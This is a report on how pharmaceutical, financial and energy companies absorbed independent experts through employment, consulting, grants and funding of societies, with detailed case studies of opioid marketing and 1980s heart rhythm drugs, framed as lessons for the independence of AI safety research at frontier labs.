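# How Drug, Finance and Energy Companies Drew In Independent Experts, and What It Implies for AI Safety Research

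## What does it mean for an industry to absorb independent experts?

An industry absorbs independent experts when specialists who judged its products from outside come to work for it, advise it or depend on its money. Drug makers, banks, nuclear utilities and oil companies have all drawn in university scientists, doctors and economists. In this report, an independent expert is a specialist whose income, career and access to data do not depend on the companies whose products they judge. A university cardiologist who tests drugs with public money is independent, but she stops being so if she takes a consulting contract from the maker of one of those drugs, even if she remains honest. The term "absorption" does not imply that the move did harm.

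Societies rely on independent experts because almost nobody else can tell whether a drug, a reactor or a mortgage bond is safe. Part of their work is research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how regulation usually comes about: somebody notices a possible harm, researchers establish that the product causes it, and others find a remedy and show that it works at an acceptable cost. Companies often notice the harm first. Asbestos firms saw lung disease in their own employees, and Exxon's scientists predicted global warming with remarkable accuracy in the late 1970s. According to the paper, neither industry disclosed what it knew, and the scale of the harm became clear only as outside research accumulated.

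Experts also check one another. *Conflict of Interest*, a 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine, describes conflicting reviews of one class of antidepressants in children. A review of the published trials found the drugs safe and effective. Another review included trials that companies had left unpublished, and found that the risks outweighed the benefits for every drug but one.

Regulators badly need independent experts to check what companies tell them, because the companies hold much of the information. The law professor James Kwak recalled in a ProMarket interview that Gary Gensler, when he ran the US derivatives regulator, said 95 percent of his meetings were with banks and industry associations. Patients and newspaper readers are in a worse position because they cannot check the work themselves and have to decide whom to believe.

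### The forms of absorption

A company that employs an expert gets all of the expert's working time and tends to impose the tightest restrictions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that scientists at technology companies generally sign extensive non-disclosure agreements and need the company's approval before they publish. In exchange, they get data and budgets that university laboratories cannot match.

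In a consultancy, a company buys an expert's advice by the hour. The US government requires drug and device companies to report what they pay doctors. *Natures of Payment*, the official guide to the payment categories from CMS (the agency that runs Medicare), gives the example of a physician who spends about ten hours a month helping a company design a study. She keeps her university post and most of her freedom to publish, but consultants typically give up the right to talk about what they learned inside the company.

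Companies pay experts speaking fees because colleagues trust those experts. In another of the guide's examples, a company invites a physician who often prescribes its drug to talk about it to other doctors at a local restaurant, and pays for both the preparation time and the talk. (CMS classifies this example as consulting, which shows how much the categories overlap.) A specialist whom a company pays because colleagues follow his or her lead is called a "key opinion leader". The contract doesn't need to forbid criticism of the drug, because a speaker who criticises it is unlikely to be invited back. The National Academies report that some companies went on to track what the doctors in the audience prescribed.

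Grants pay for research that experts carry out in their own institutions, and the restrictions depend on the contract. A company may want the power to withhold or censor results. Universities can refuse, but the company may then take the work to a commercial research firm, or to a centre abroad, that accepts its terms. An endowed chair, a professorship that a donor's gift funds permanently, may place no restriction on the professor. The money goes to the university, so the danger is an institutional conflict. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, an article on the lessons of tobacco, uses this term for cases where another body's interests may unduly influence an organisation's own aims.

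A company pays a director for oversight and for a respected name, and the director owes the company a legal duty of loyalty. The hope of a board seat can also restrain people who never get one. Zingales (2014), in *Preventing Economists' Capture*, points out that an economist who has criticised executive pay makes an unattractive director, so anyone hoping for a seat has a reason to find executive pay reasonable. Equity influences experts without any legal duty or restriction on what they say, because an expert who owns part of a company gains or loses with its product, even long after any work for the company has ended.

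Confidential retainers pay experts to be available, often for lawsuits, and to keep quiet about the arrangement. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 studies and reports of corporate influence on science across eight industries, and it lists concealing the recruitment of scientists among the strategies used. Lawyers also want witnesses who have never contradicted themselves, Zingales observes, which gives a professor who hopes for court work a reason to stop changing his mind in print.

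### Four effects in a field of ten

People who argue about industry money often conflate four effects. Influence means experts' views change. Selection means experts keep their views, but those whose views favour the industry advance. Silence means experts cannot say or publish what they know. Depletion means too few experts, or too few good ones, remain outside the industry, whatever their views.

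Suppose ten scientists study whether a coating on frying pans damages the liver. Five suspect that it does and five doubt it. All ten are publicly funded, publish freely and have no tie to the manufacturer. A government panel on the coating has four seats, and each camp holds two.

Suppose the manufacturer invites everyone to an annual workshop but pays nobody and provides no data. If two of the worried scientists adopt its view after some years of friendly contact, without any new evidence, the manufacturer has influenced them.

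Now suppose instead that nobody changes their mind. The manufacturer sends the doubters' papers to journalists and praises their work to the officials who fill the panel, until doubters hold all four seats. This is selection, and it happened without anyone lying or taking money. In practice, selection mostly works through grants, and it is then called industrial selection. Philosophers of science have also modelled this process formally. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research on heart rhythm drugs, where companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe, and the funding helped those scientists rise to the top of the field.

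To illustrate silence, suppose two of the worried scientists used to work for the manufacturer. They left years ago, and their only remaining obligation to it is a confidentiality agreement that never expires. The agreement bars them from publishing the information that worries them.

A company can cause depletion just by offering good salaries. The manufacturer hires four scientists, two from each camp, and lets them think and publish as they please, which leaves six independent scientists. If the four who left include the only two people able to read the liver biopsies, the government has nobody to check the company's reading of them.

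| Case | Suspect harm | Panel seats held by those who suspect harm | Free to publish | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Influence | 3 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Selection | 5 of 10 | 0 of 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Silence | 5 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Depletion | 5 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 10 | 6 |

In real cases, these effects can overlap. A single grant can win over the scientist who receives it, advance their career, bind them to secrecy and leave one fewer independent expert. Distinguishing the effects still matters for interpreting evidence. If industry-funded scientists hold industry-friendly views, the funding may have influenced them, or companies may have chosen scientists who already held those views, and the pattern fits both explanations equally well. The distinction also matters for choosing remedies, since ending secrecy agreements would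 free the two silent scientists to speak but would not replace the four who left.

### Conflict of interest and capture

A conflict of interest can exist without any of these effects. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the same 2009 National Academies report, defines it as a situation that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly sway professional judgement about a primary one. Primary interests include sound research and the welfare of patients, while secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. The conflict exists even if the expert's judgement is never swayed. Outsiders can rarely establish an expert's motives, and the damage may be done by the time somebody competent has judged the decision itself.

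Rules focus on money because it is easy to count, but the Institute's committee did not think it necessarily more corrupting than ambition. People disagree about how far the term "conflict of interest" should extend beyond money. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* treats training, a favourite topic and a university job as inherent in being a scientist, and reserves "conflict" for cases where others rely on the expert's judgement and one interest should take priority.

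Regulatory capture is the corresponding failure in a public body, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people diagnose it far too easily. They say a claim of capture needs an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. They give the example of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who wrote to a railroad president in 1892 to assure him that the new federal railroad commission would grow more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, though it is only a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish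 weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation, from strong capture, which is so bad that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new agency and a new policy.

Zingales describes how regulators can come to favor an industry without being bribed. A regulator's best next job is usually in the industry, and an investment bank is unlikely to hire someone who has criticized derivatives. Regulators also need information that firms can share or withhold, so both sides learn to be accommodating. And people trained in a technology tend to think well of it and to ask friends with the same training for advice. Zingales quotes a US Treasury official who recalled that during the financial crisis every call from Manhattan's 212 area code had the same message, "Buy the toxic assets."

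Zingales then applies the argument to his own profession. Academic economists compete for proprietary data, and they need a reputation for treating their sources nicely to get it. Business people and officials are also the natural audience for applied work, so the economists who please them become prominent, even if none of them set out to please. Zingales does not think this capture is complete. Economists who use public data or write for a wide readership are harder to capture, though he suspects those who write for a wide readership of pandering to readers who enjoy seeing business criticised.

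Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, takes the idea further from money by arguing that regulators lean toward the views of people they see as like themselves, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. In one experiment he cites, players in a bargaining game offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the label was effectively random. He also describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new US consumer finance bureau to a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's own regulator, whom he had mistaken for one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

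Cultural capture is a plausible explanation, but it is hard to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) "completely" concedes that regulatory decisions have too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of cultural capture. He also accepts that it need not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. The idea is therefore weak as a charge against any particular regulator, but more useful as a reason for regulators to hear from a wider range of people. The Tobin Project's volume, which includes chapters by Kwak and Zingales, lists cultivating diverse and independent experts among its protections against capture.

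### The case for industry ties

Defenders of industry ties argue that companies have resources universities lack. The National Academies cite estimates from the early 2000s that a new drug takes 15 years and more than $800 million to develop on average, and that only about a tenth of the drugs that enter clinical testing win approval. A university or government laboratory often makes the basic discovery, but a company usually has to turn it into a drug patients can take. Doctors who work with device makers describe the same dependence. In *How physician relationships with neurotechnology companies impact clinical practice*, all 13 physicians interviewed named at least one benefit of these relationships, such as early access to new technology or faster research.

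People close to a subject also tend to know more about it. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied the scientists who review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Li measured closeness to a field, not financial ties to a company, which may have different effects. Still, the result suggests a risk in filling a panel with people who have no stake in the subject, because they may not know much about it.

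Some defenders also think the suspicion is unfair. They argue that bias from money is rare, that the rules burden an honest majority, and that ambition or a pet theory can distort judgement just as badly. The cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum made a similar case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015 and drew many angry replies. She told CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that nobody wins when a company sponsors a trial with robust data "and we refuse to use it". Vikas Saini, who runs a health care think tank, gave the best reply in that dispute. He accepted that companies and doctors must work together, and asked at what stage and on what conditions. Letting a company help design the decisive trial of a product on which it stands to make hundreds of millions of dollars is very different from sharing ideas or running a pilot study.

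### Frontier labs

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They hire and fund people who do AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and they control the models that external evaluators such as METR need to test. This report compares them with drug, finance and energy companies because the industry that may face regulation also holds much of the evidence and pays many of the people who can interpret it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make this argument about technology companies in general, although most of their cases come from social media. They want collaboration to continue because it gives academics data and a way to get their findings into products. Kwak told ProMarket that cultural capture is likely where an industry looks like the future and its subject is very technical,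 and AI meets both conditions. But he added that technology companies often have powerful opponents in other industries, as they did over net neutrality, while the housing boom of the early 2000s had hardly any.

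## How did opioid makers use pain specialists and medical societies?

Opioid makers paid pain specialists to speak, write and advise, and funded the medical societies through which those specialists reached other doctors. Lawsuits later forced the companies to hand over internal records, so this is one of the best documented cases of absorption in any industry. The public archive of these records held more than 3 million documents in April 2023, according to *Evaluation of the strategies opioid manufacturers used to recruit health professionals* (Lee, Tsui and colleagues, 2024).

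Opioids are a family of painkillers that includes morphine, oxycodone and fentanyl. Doctors commonly use them for severe cancer pain without controversy, but their use for chronic pain from other causes, such as a bad back, is disputed. Such pain can last for decades and affects far more people. Many doctors would not prescribe opioids for it because they feared addiction, so a company that could ease this fear stood to gain a very large market. Between 1999 and 2021, about 280,000 Americans died of prescription opioid overdoses, according to official figures cited in *Promoting opioids, a story about how to influence medical science and opinions* (Bernisson and Sismondo, 2024).

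### The medical argument

Doctors made the argument for prescribing more opioids, and some made it before the marketing began. In 1986 the pain specialists Russell Portenoy and Kathleen Foley described 38 patients who took opioids for chronic pain not caused by cancer, and concluded that long-term treatment could be safe for some people. Results from 38 patients with no comparison group could justify a proper trial, but not an estimate of how many people in a wider population would become addicted.

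Companies also relied on a one-paragraph letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in a medical journal in 1980. It gave the rate of addiction among patients who had received opioids in hospital, but did not make clear how long they were followed. It provided no evidence about people who take the drugs at home for years. Purdue Pharma, which made the slow-release oxycodone pill OxyContin, gave its sales force a template letter to reassure worried doctors. The template cited Porter and Jick but misstated how long the patients had been treated.

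In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) describe this template by tracing 15 scientific papers through the archive. The papers appeared in 3,666 documents, in support of five claims that the researchers consider inaccurate. One claim was that patients who seem addicted may have "pseudoaddiction", meaning that they ask for more drugs only because their pain is undertreated, and that a higher dose would help. The idea came from a report on a single patient, yet by 2014 a network of clinicians who treat homeless people was advising doctors to rule out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing a drug problem. The network may simply have trusted the literature. Gupta and colleagues started from claims they judged false and looked for the papers behind them, so their study doesn't show how often companies cited research fairly.

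In 1997 the American Pain Society and the American Academy of Pain Medicine issued a joint consensus statement that endorsed opioids for chronic pain and described the risk of addiction as low. David Haddox, a co-author of the pseudoaddiction report, chaired the committee that wrote the statement and later became a Purdue executive. Purdue paid the American Pain Society about $3 million between 1997 and 2012, according to *Findings from the Investigation of Opioid Manufacturers’ Financial Relationships with Patient Advocacy*, a memo by US senators Grassley and Wyden (2020). The societies might have issued the statement without the money, because leading pain specialists had been making the same argument for a decade.

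In 2012 Portenoy told the *Wall Street Journal* that some of what he had taught about opioids was misinformation by the standards of that year. *Pharmaceutical industry use of key opinion leaders to market prescription opioids* (Gac, Tavares and colleagues, 2024) quotes a court declaration in which he said that company grants for research on drugs already on the market almost always served the company's interest in showing benefits. He also said that companies paid for very little research on addiction from the 1980s to the 2000s. If he is right, the field would not have learned how many patients became addicted even if every pain researcher had been honest, because few people had the money to find out.

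### Finding specialists who already agreed

Gac and colleagues read the first 503 documents to come out of Oklahoma's lawsuit against opioid makers, more than 62,000 pages, and closely analysed 15 of them. In a 2002 email, an employee of Janssen, the drug arm of Johnson & Johnson, sorted specialists into advocates, neutrals and opponents. She wrote that opponents kept sales representatives out of their departments or got "hysterical" about abuse. Advocates could give perfectly balanced talks, but they also told Janssen about upcoming publications and checked draft guidelines for a suitable mention of Duragesic, its fentanyl patch. Cephalon, which sold another fentanyl product, divided doctors into "good eggs" and "bad eggs".

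Janssen also surveyed 1,000 doctors who prescribed a lot of Duragesic to find out whose opinions they followed. The survey produced 886 names, few of which came up more than once. A draft Cephalon presentation from 2005 shows why companies wanted this information. According to the presentation, fewer than 100 opinion leaders influenced hundreds of prescribers, and fewer than 500 prescribers generated a large share of revenue.

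Most of this is selection, in the sense used in the previous section. A company had little need to change a specialist's mind if it could find one who already agreed and give that person a bigger audience. This also explains how a speaker could take the money and still believe everything in the talk. Sometimes the experts were even more cautious about bad publicity than the company. In November 2001 Janssen asked its advisory board of pain specialists whether it should discuss Duragesic's potential for abuse, and they unanimously said no. They thought the subject was bad for patients, prescribers and this class of drugs.

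One member of the research team chose the 15 documents because they described recruitment most fully, so they may not be typical. Bernisson and Sismondo studied contracts, which are closer to routine business. They searched the records of Mallinckrodt, which sold nearly 40 percent of US prescription opioids, and found 876 contracts for producing or spreading medical science, mostly from 2011 to 2014. These include 245 consulting agreements, 170 grants and 69 agreements with authors.

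Much of the work went to medical communication companies, which write papers and run events for drug makers. A 2013 contract was for six conference abstracts in support of a forthcoming opioid, and it named no authors. The communication company would write the abstracts, and whoever eventually signed them would have little opportunity to contribute. Another contract paid $677,110 for 175 talks in three months, or almost $3,900 a talk. Speakers at such events normally can't depart from the approved slides, because US regulators treat the talks as promotion. Mallinckrodt also spent $2.5 million on one programme of continuing medical education, the accredited courses that doctors must take to keep their licences.

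Bernisson and Sismondo argue that most local speakers had little influence until a company hired them and gave them training, contacts and an audience. Companies could therefore create opinion leaders as well as find them.

The archive lacks most of the contracts that the communication companies drew up, so the true number is higher than 876. But the contracts don't show whether what Mallinckrodt bought had the effect it wanted. The company probably commissioned fewer than ten journal articles a year about its opioids, and its generic pills were already selling in very large quantities.

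### Societies, guidelines and state policy

Doctors are less likely to discount a patient charity or a national guideline than a speaker paid by a drug company. Grassley and Wyden traced about $65 million that opioid makers and related companies had given to nonprofit groups since 1997. Their clearest example is the American Pain Foundation, a patient group whose largest funder in its early years was Purdue. One of the foundation's goals in 1998 was to reduce the share of Americans who thought it was easy to become addicted to pain medicine. In 2007 a Purdue official suggested that the foundation's draft talking points for a meeting of drug makers and advocacy groups appeal to doctors' moral duty to treat suffering, and a foundation employee amended the text to match.

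Some of the money went to bodies that set medical standards. Purdue paid $2.1 million to the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. Most of the industry's support for the commission's pain work came between 2000 and 2002, while it was preparing a pain care guide for clinicians. The guide stated that there was no evidence that addiction was a significant issue when people received opioids for pain.

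The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license doctors, received about $1.3 million from Purdue, Johnson & Johnson and Endo between 2007 and 2012. These payments came too late to explain why state boards loosened their rules on opioids for chronic pain, which they did in the 1990s after lobbying by groups such as the American Pain Society.

In 2018 Claire McCaskill, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, published a report on five opioid makers and 14 advocacy groups. The companies gave the groups $8.86 million between 2012 and 2017, and paid more than $1.6 million to doctors affiliated with the groups. The committee's *Millions in Payments Among Findings of McCaskill Opioid Investigation* reports that several groups got most of their outside contributions from opioid makers in some years. The Academy of Integrative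 Pain Management, which received more than $1.2 million, took part in lobbying on opioids in 18 states, including efforts to block limits on prescribing.

Other groups depended on the drug industry in general more than on opioid makers. The Alliance for Patient Access, a network of doctors that lobbies for access to medicines, had revenue of about $2 million in 2017. Drug companies supplied 90 percent of it, but Grassley and Wyden attribute only 17 percent to three opioid makers. In 2015 one of the alliance's directors wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in support of a new oxycodone capsule, and mentioned that he had been an investigator for the drug. Its maker began paying him directly the following year, and had paid him more than $148,000 by 2020. Those payments came too late to influence his letter, although a specialist may well expect companies to reward support later.

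Most of the groups in McCaskill's report strongly criticised the 2016 guideline in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended limits on opioids for chronic pain. The Washington Legal Foundation, which received $500,000 from Purdue, called it biased and procedurally flawed. The critics had a point, at least about how people would use the guideline, because the CDC itself later warned that doctors and insurers were applying it too rigidly and issued a more flexible version in 2022. So a group's opposition to the guideline is poor evidence that it had sold its opinion.

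Before the CDC acted, doctors relied largely on guidelines from professional societies, states and health systems. Spithoff, Leece and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers of the opioid crisis*, checked 13 guidelines published between 2009 and 2012 for seven warning signs of bias. They found 43 instances, an average of 3.3 per guideline, but only 13 concerned industry money. The rest concerned matters such as the lack of a methods expert or a patient representative. The count of 13 may be too low, because four guidelines lacked information on members' conflicts of interest, and none of the four societies that took drug company money declared it in its guideline.

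Six of the panels also had few or no experts in addiction, who would have seen the patients for whom treatment went wrong. The 2009 guideline from the American Pain Society and the American Academy of Pain Medicine had five of the seven warning signs, even though it had received the highest quality score in an earlier review. Spithoff and colleagues compared the warning signs with quality scores, not with the panels' advice, so their study shows a risk of bias but not that conflicted panels recommended opioids more freely.

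### Paid seats at meetings with regulators

Companies also paid to discuss how the FDA should judge their drugs. Robert Dworkin, a medical professor at Rochester, and Dennis Turk, who held a similar post at the University of Washington, founded IMMPACT, a group that held meetings on the design of painkiller trials. WORLD's *Pills and bills* reported that a company paid up to $35,000 to take part, while officials from the FDA and the National Institutes of Health attended free. The professors collected as much as $50,000 each, and CBS News reported that they used the money for research accounts, assistants and expenses.

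When a company representative complained about the price in 2003, Dworkin emailed Turk that the companies were getting a huge amount for very little money. The first benefit he listed was "impact on FDA thinking" (email reproduced in Drug Shortage Report, 2013).

The meetings helped promote a trial design called enriched enrolment. In the usual version, every patient first takes the drug, and only those who tolerate it and seem to benefit go on to the placebo comparison. These trials are cheaper and quicker, and they can detect a benefit that an ordinary trial would miss. But they only measure how the drug works in people who have already done well on it, which is a serious limitation if the main worry is what happens to everyone else.

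IMMPACT's stated goal was to improve trials, which is hard to do without the people who run them. In a statement reposted on Seenthis, the FDA said that its officials had not profited and that it was "unaware of any improprieties". An official at the National Institutes of Health had been less comfortable, and had asked the organisers whether the meetings might look like "pay to play". The Columbia Journalism Review noted that two of the FDA officials later became consultants to drug companies. Senators were still pressing the agency and the professors for details four months after the story broke (Gaffney, 2014, *FDA 'Pay-to-Play' Scandal Drags on as Senators Press Agency, Academics for Details*). The emails show that the organisers sold access and believed it was valuable, but not that the FDA approved any drug it would otherwise have refused.

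### Did the payments increase prescribing?

Companies can waste money on marketing, so the scale of the campaign doesn't prove that it worked. Zezza and Bachhuber (2018), in *Payments from drug companies to physicians are associated with higher volume*, tested the link between payments and prescriptions by combining the federal register of company payments with Medicare prescribing records for 2013 to 2015. They identified 6,322 doctors who received opioid-related payments in 2014 and 2015 but not in 2013. They matched these doctors with unpaid ones in the same state and specialty with similar opioid spending in 2013, then compared how much each group's prescribing changed.

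Annual spending on the paid doctors' opioid prescriptions rose from $30,444 to $38,468, while spending for the unpaid doctors rose from $30,191 to $32,043. The paid doctors' spending therefore grew by about $6,200 more. On average they had received only $251 over the two years, in six or seven payments, and the increase was larger for doctors who received more:

| Payments received, 2014–2015 | Doctors | Opioid spending in 2013 | Extra increase compared with unpaid doctors |
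|---|---|---|---|
| Under $45 | 2,119 | $21,835 | $902 |
| $45 to $91 | 2,055 | $28,288 | $2,090 |
| $91 to $327 | 1,829 | $38,990 | $8,796 |
| $327 or more | 319 | $50,520 | $52,307 |

This pattern is consistent with payments causing doctors to prescribe more, but the doctors who received the most were already the heaviest prescribers before anyone paid them, and sales representatives have good reason to court a doctor whose prescribing is rising quickly. Lee and colleagues found that representatives of Insys, which sold a fentanyl spray for cancer pain, similarly listed the doctors most likely to prescribe the spray and profiled possible speakers. In Zezza and Bachhuber's study, spending on antibiotics also rose for the paid doctors relative to the unpaid ones. They suggest that marketing may make doctors prescribe more of everything, but the paid doctors' practices may also have been growing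 faster.

The evidence for a smaller effect is stronger. Another 8,669 doctors received their first payments in 2015, averaging $40. Compared with their matched group, they prescribed an extra 557 daily doses a year, about 5 percent of their earlier total. Their prescribing had followed a similar trend to the matched group's before the payments, and their antibiotic spending did not diverge significantly from that group's. The records don't show whether each payment came before the prescriptions, but small payments, such as a free lunch, probably did raise prescribing a little.

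Even so, the study tests only the last step, from a payment to the doctor who signs the prescription. Most of these doctors worked in primary care and weren't writing guidelines or advising Janssen. The data also begin in 2013, when most of the rise in prescribing was over. There is some indirect evidence that guidelines influence prescribing. Spithoff and colleagues cite research which found that the CDC's cautious 2016 guideline reduced prescribing, so permissive guidelines probably helped to raise it.

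The societies and their funders say they were speaking for patients whom doctors had left in pain. Purdue told The Washington Times (2018) that it supported groups interested in helping patients receive appropriate care. In 2014, the Alliance for Patient Access urged the National Institutes of Health to study what happens to people whose pain goes untreated, including depression and suicide. These harms are real, and people could worry about them without industry funding. But that concern doesn't explain why industry-backed material so often played down addiction, since a group that cares about patients in pain has good reason to want to know which of them the treatment will harm.

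The epidemic also had causes that had little to do with experts. Gupta and colleagues point to poor monitoring of the supply chain from factories to pharmacies. Heroin and illicit fentanyl later overtook prescription drugs as the main drivers of the epidemic, although prescription opioids were still involved in about 40 percent of overdoses in 2015. Mallinckrodt's case also suggests that experts were not responsible for everything, since the company aimed its scientific campaign mainly at new branded drugs while its generics dominated the market.

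Experts were probably most useful to opioid makers in the 1990s, when the companies still had to persuade doctors that opioids were safe for chronic pain. Sales representatives needed papers and respected names to cite. Later, independent advice may also have protected doctors from marketing. Insys planned to focus on cancer doctors outside the big academic hospitals, partly because it expected them to have less access to pain and palliative care specialists and so be more receptive to its spray.

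### Settlements and the fate of the societies

Purdue pleaded guilty in 2007 to misbranding OxyContin, with fines of $600 million. In its strategic plan four years later, the company complained that the settlement had damaged its relations with key opinion leaders, and proposed to win them back. In 2019 a jury convicted Insys executives of racketeering conspiracy, and the company paid $225 million. Mallinckrodt announced a $1.6 billion settlement in 2020 and then declared bankruptcy, according to Mulvihill's *Senate report* for the Associated Press. The US Supreme Court threw out Purdue's first bankruptcy settlement in 2024, and in November 2025 a judge approved a new one, worth about $7.4 billion, from the company and the Sackler family that owned it. These cases covered deceptive marketing in general, and Gac and colleagues know of none that focused specifically on the use of key opinion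 leaders.

The American Pain Foundation has closed, and the American Pain Society filed for bankruptcy in June 2019 because of the cost of opioid lawsuits. On the day it filed, it received a letter from Senators Grassley and Wyden asking about its funding. Other groups kept taking the money. Companies that sold opioids or related treatments paid the groups in the senators' inquiry almost $30 million between 2012 and 2019, including more than $4 million to the International Association for the Study of Pain. The association said that Pfizer, its largest donor among opioid makers, had no influence over the projects Pfizer funded. The Federation of State Medical Boards stopped accepting drug company money soon after the Senate's first inquiry in 2012, and was the only group in the later inquiry to report receiving none.

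## Does industry money change experts' views or select them?

Industry money can change experts' views, and it can also select experts whose views already suit the company. Selection can bias a whole field even if nobody who takes the money changes their mind. Janssen's lists of friendly and unfriendly pain specialists show that it selected experts this way, but not how its choices affected the science. A group of heart drugs from the 1980s is a better test, because a public trial eventually showed that the method the companies favoured had given the wrong answer.

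### The heart rhythm drugs

Many heart attack survivors develop extra heartbeats. They usually don't notice these beats, but they are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. *The Fundamental Antagonism* (Holman, 2015) traces the idea of treating extra beats to a 1978 speech by the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, who proposed that drugs which suppress them might prevent some of these deaths. Lown was cautious because the drugs could also disturb the heart's rhythm. He thought most people with extra beats needed only reassurance, and that the benefits of the drugs outweighed the risks only in the two most severe of his five grades. Those limits would have excluded nearly 85 percent of the patients manufacturers hoped to sell to.

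Lown's group tested drugs by counting deaths, while two other cardiologists, Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, counted extra heartbeats. Extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Counting them gave an answer in days or weeks, whereas a survival study took years and cost far more. They had a respectable reason for using extra beats. Some patients had been wearing heart monitors when they died, and about 80 percent of their recordings showed a dangerously fast rhythm, which doctors knew an extra beat could set off.

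Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, report that manufacturers looking for academic partners approached people like Morganroth and Winkle. The companies also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the FDA should judge the drugs. Speakers there argued that counting deaths was too expensive and that Lown's grades were unsuitable for research. Researchers who disagreed attended but gave no talks. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, recounts that the FDA accepted the suppression of extra beats as a surrogate, although several of its own staff acknowledged that it did not guarantee any benefit to patients. The drug companies had made an open question look settled, which Leefmann calls "manufactured certainty". Tobacco companies, by contrast, had worked to create doubt about a settled question.

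Winkle then changed his mind. While he was testing encainide for Bristol-Myers, one of his patients developed a rapid heartbeat that was extremely hard to reverse. He reviewed 140 other cases and found ten further serious incidents, some fatal. Journals rejected his paper three times before an editor he knew accepted it. Companies cancelled his contracts, and Holman reports that none hired him for research again. Morganroth kept his funding and published prolifically, and researchers in his position wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. By the middle of the decade, even cardiologists without industry money were judging drugs by their effect on extra heartbeats.

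The US National Institutes of Health finally paid for a trial that counted deaths, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Its investigators gave heart attack survivors one of the drugs and kept only those whose extra beats it suppressed, so every patient who remained was a success by the surrogate measure. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or take a placebo. The *Preliminary report* (1989) lists 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or a similar drug, flecainide, and 22 among 725 on placebo, over an average of ten months. The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

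Nobody knows how many people the drugs killed. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate of tens or even hundreds of thousands of deaths, from a book by Thomas Moore. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, reply that deaths from coronary disease fell steadily while sales of the two drugs rose and then collapsed, and that even 6,000 extra deaths a year would have shown up. (Holman counts Anderson among the academics whom industry supported.) But the death rate might not have moved even if the whole class of drugs was harmful, because the two drugs largely took sales from older drugs of the same class. CAST is good evidence only about people like its patients, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns that doctors have often extended its results to other heart conditions.

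Holman and Bruner think the money selected Morganroth rather than swayed him. The method he recommended in 1986, with industry funding, was the one he had used in 1978, before he began working with the companies. They also note that many industry-funded researchers helped to lead CAST, although those researchers may have expected it to vindicate the drugs. Winkle's story fits selection too, since he took the money, reported the harm anyway and lost his place. But colleagues who saw this had a reason to be slower to report the next side effect, and that would be influence. Holman was less certain in 2015, when he wrote that for many members of the FDA's panels it is difficult to tell whether the opinion or the money came first.

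Ordinary marketing also played a large part. 3M, which sold flecainide, published the same dosing trial six times under different academic lead authors. Bristol-Myers paid 191 doctors to take part in studies that mostly served to get them used to prescribing encainide. After CAST, the makers of similar drugs that the trial had not yet shown to be harmful wrote to doctors offering their products as replacements, and sales of one, Mexitil, rose 45 percent in a year. Doctors who had followed the science closely would have been wary of the whole class of drugs.

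### A model without corruption

A sceptic could still say that the money must have affected the cardiologists unconsciously. Holman and Bruner answered with a computer simulation in which that is impossible. They adapted an earlier model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which researchers choose between two treatments. Treatment A stands for no drug and succeeds 50 percent of the time. Treatment B stands for the drug and succeeds 45 percent of the time, so the right answer is A. The community has 20 researchers, and each round goes like this:

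1. Each researcher runs trials of whichever treatment she currently believes is better.
2. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, and revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
3. There is a 2 percent chance that one researcher, picked at random, leaves and a newcomer takes the place.

Researchers differ in productivity, running between 50 and 100 trials a round, and in method. Two people can test the same drug and count different things as a success, as Lown and Morganroth did. Holman and Bruner represent this by giving every researcher her own success rates for A and B, drawn from bell curves centred on 0.50 and 0.45. Wider curves mean more diverse methods. With a standard deviation of 0.03, about one researcher in eight would have a method that makes the drug look better than no drug. She reports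 her results honestly, but running more trials doesn't correct her, because her error comes from what she counts as a success.

Newcomers start with random beliefs and learn their method from someone already in the field. Their chance of learning from a particular researcher equals that researcher's share of the field's total output, so researchers who run more trials train more successors.

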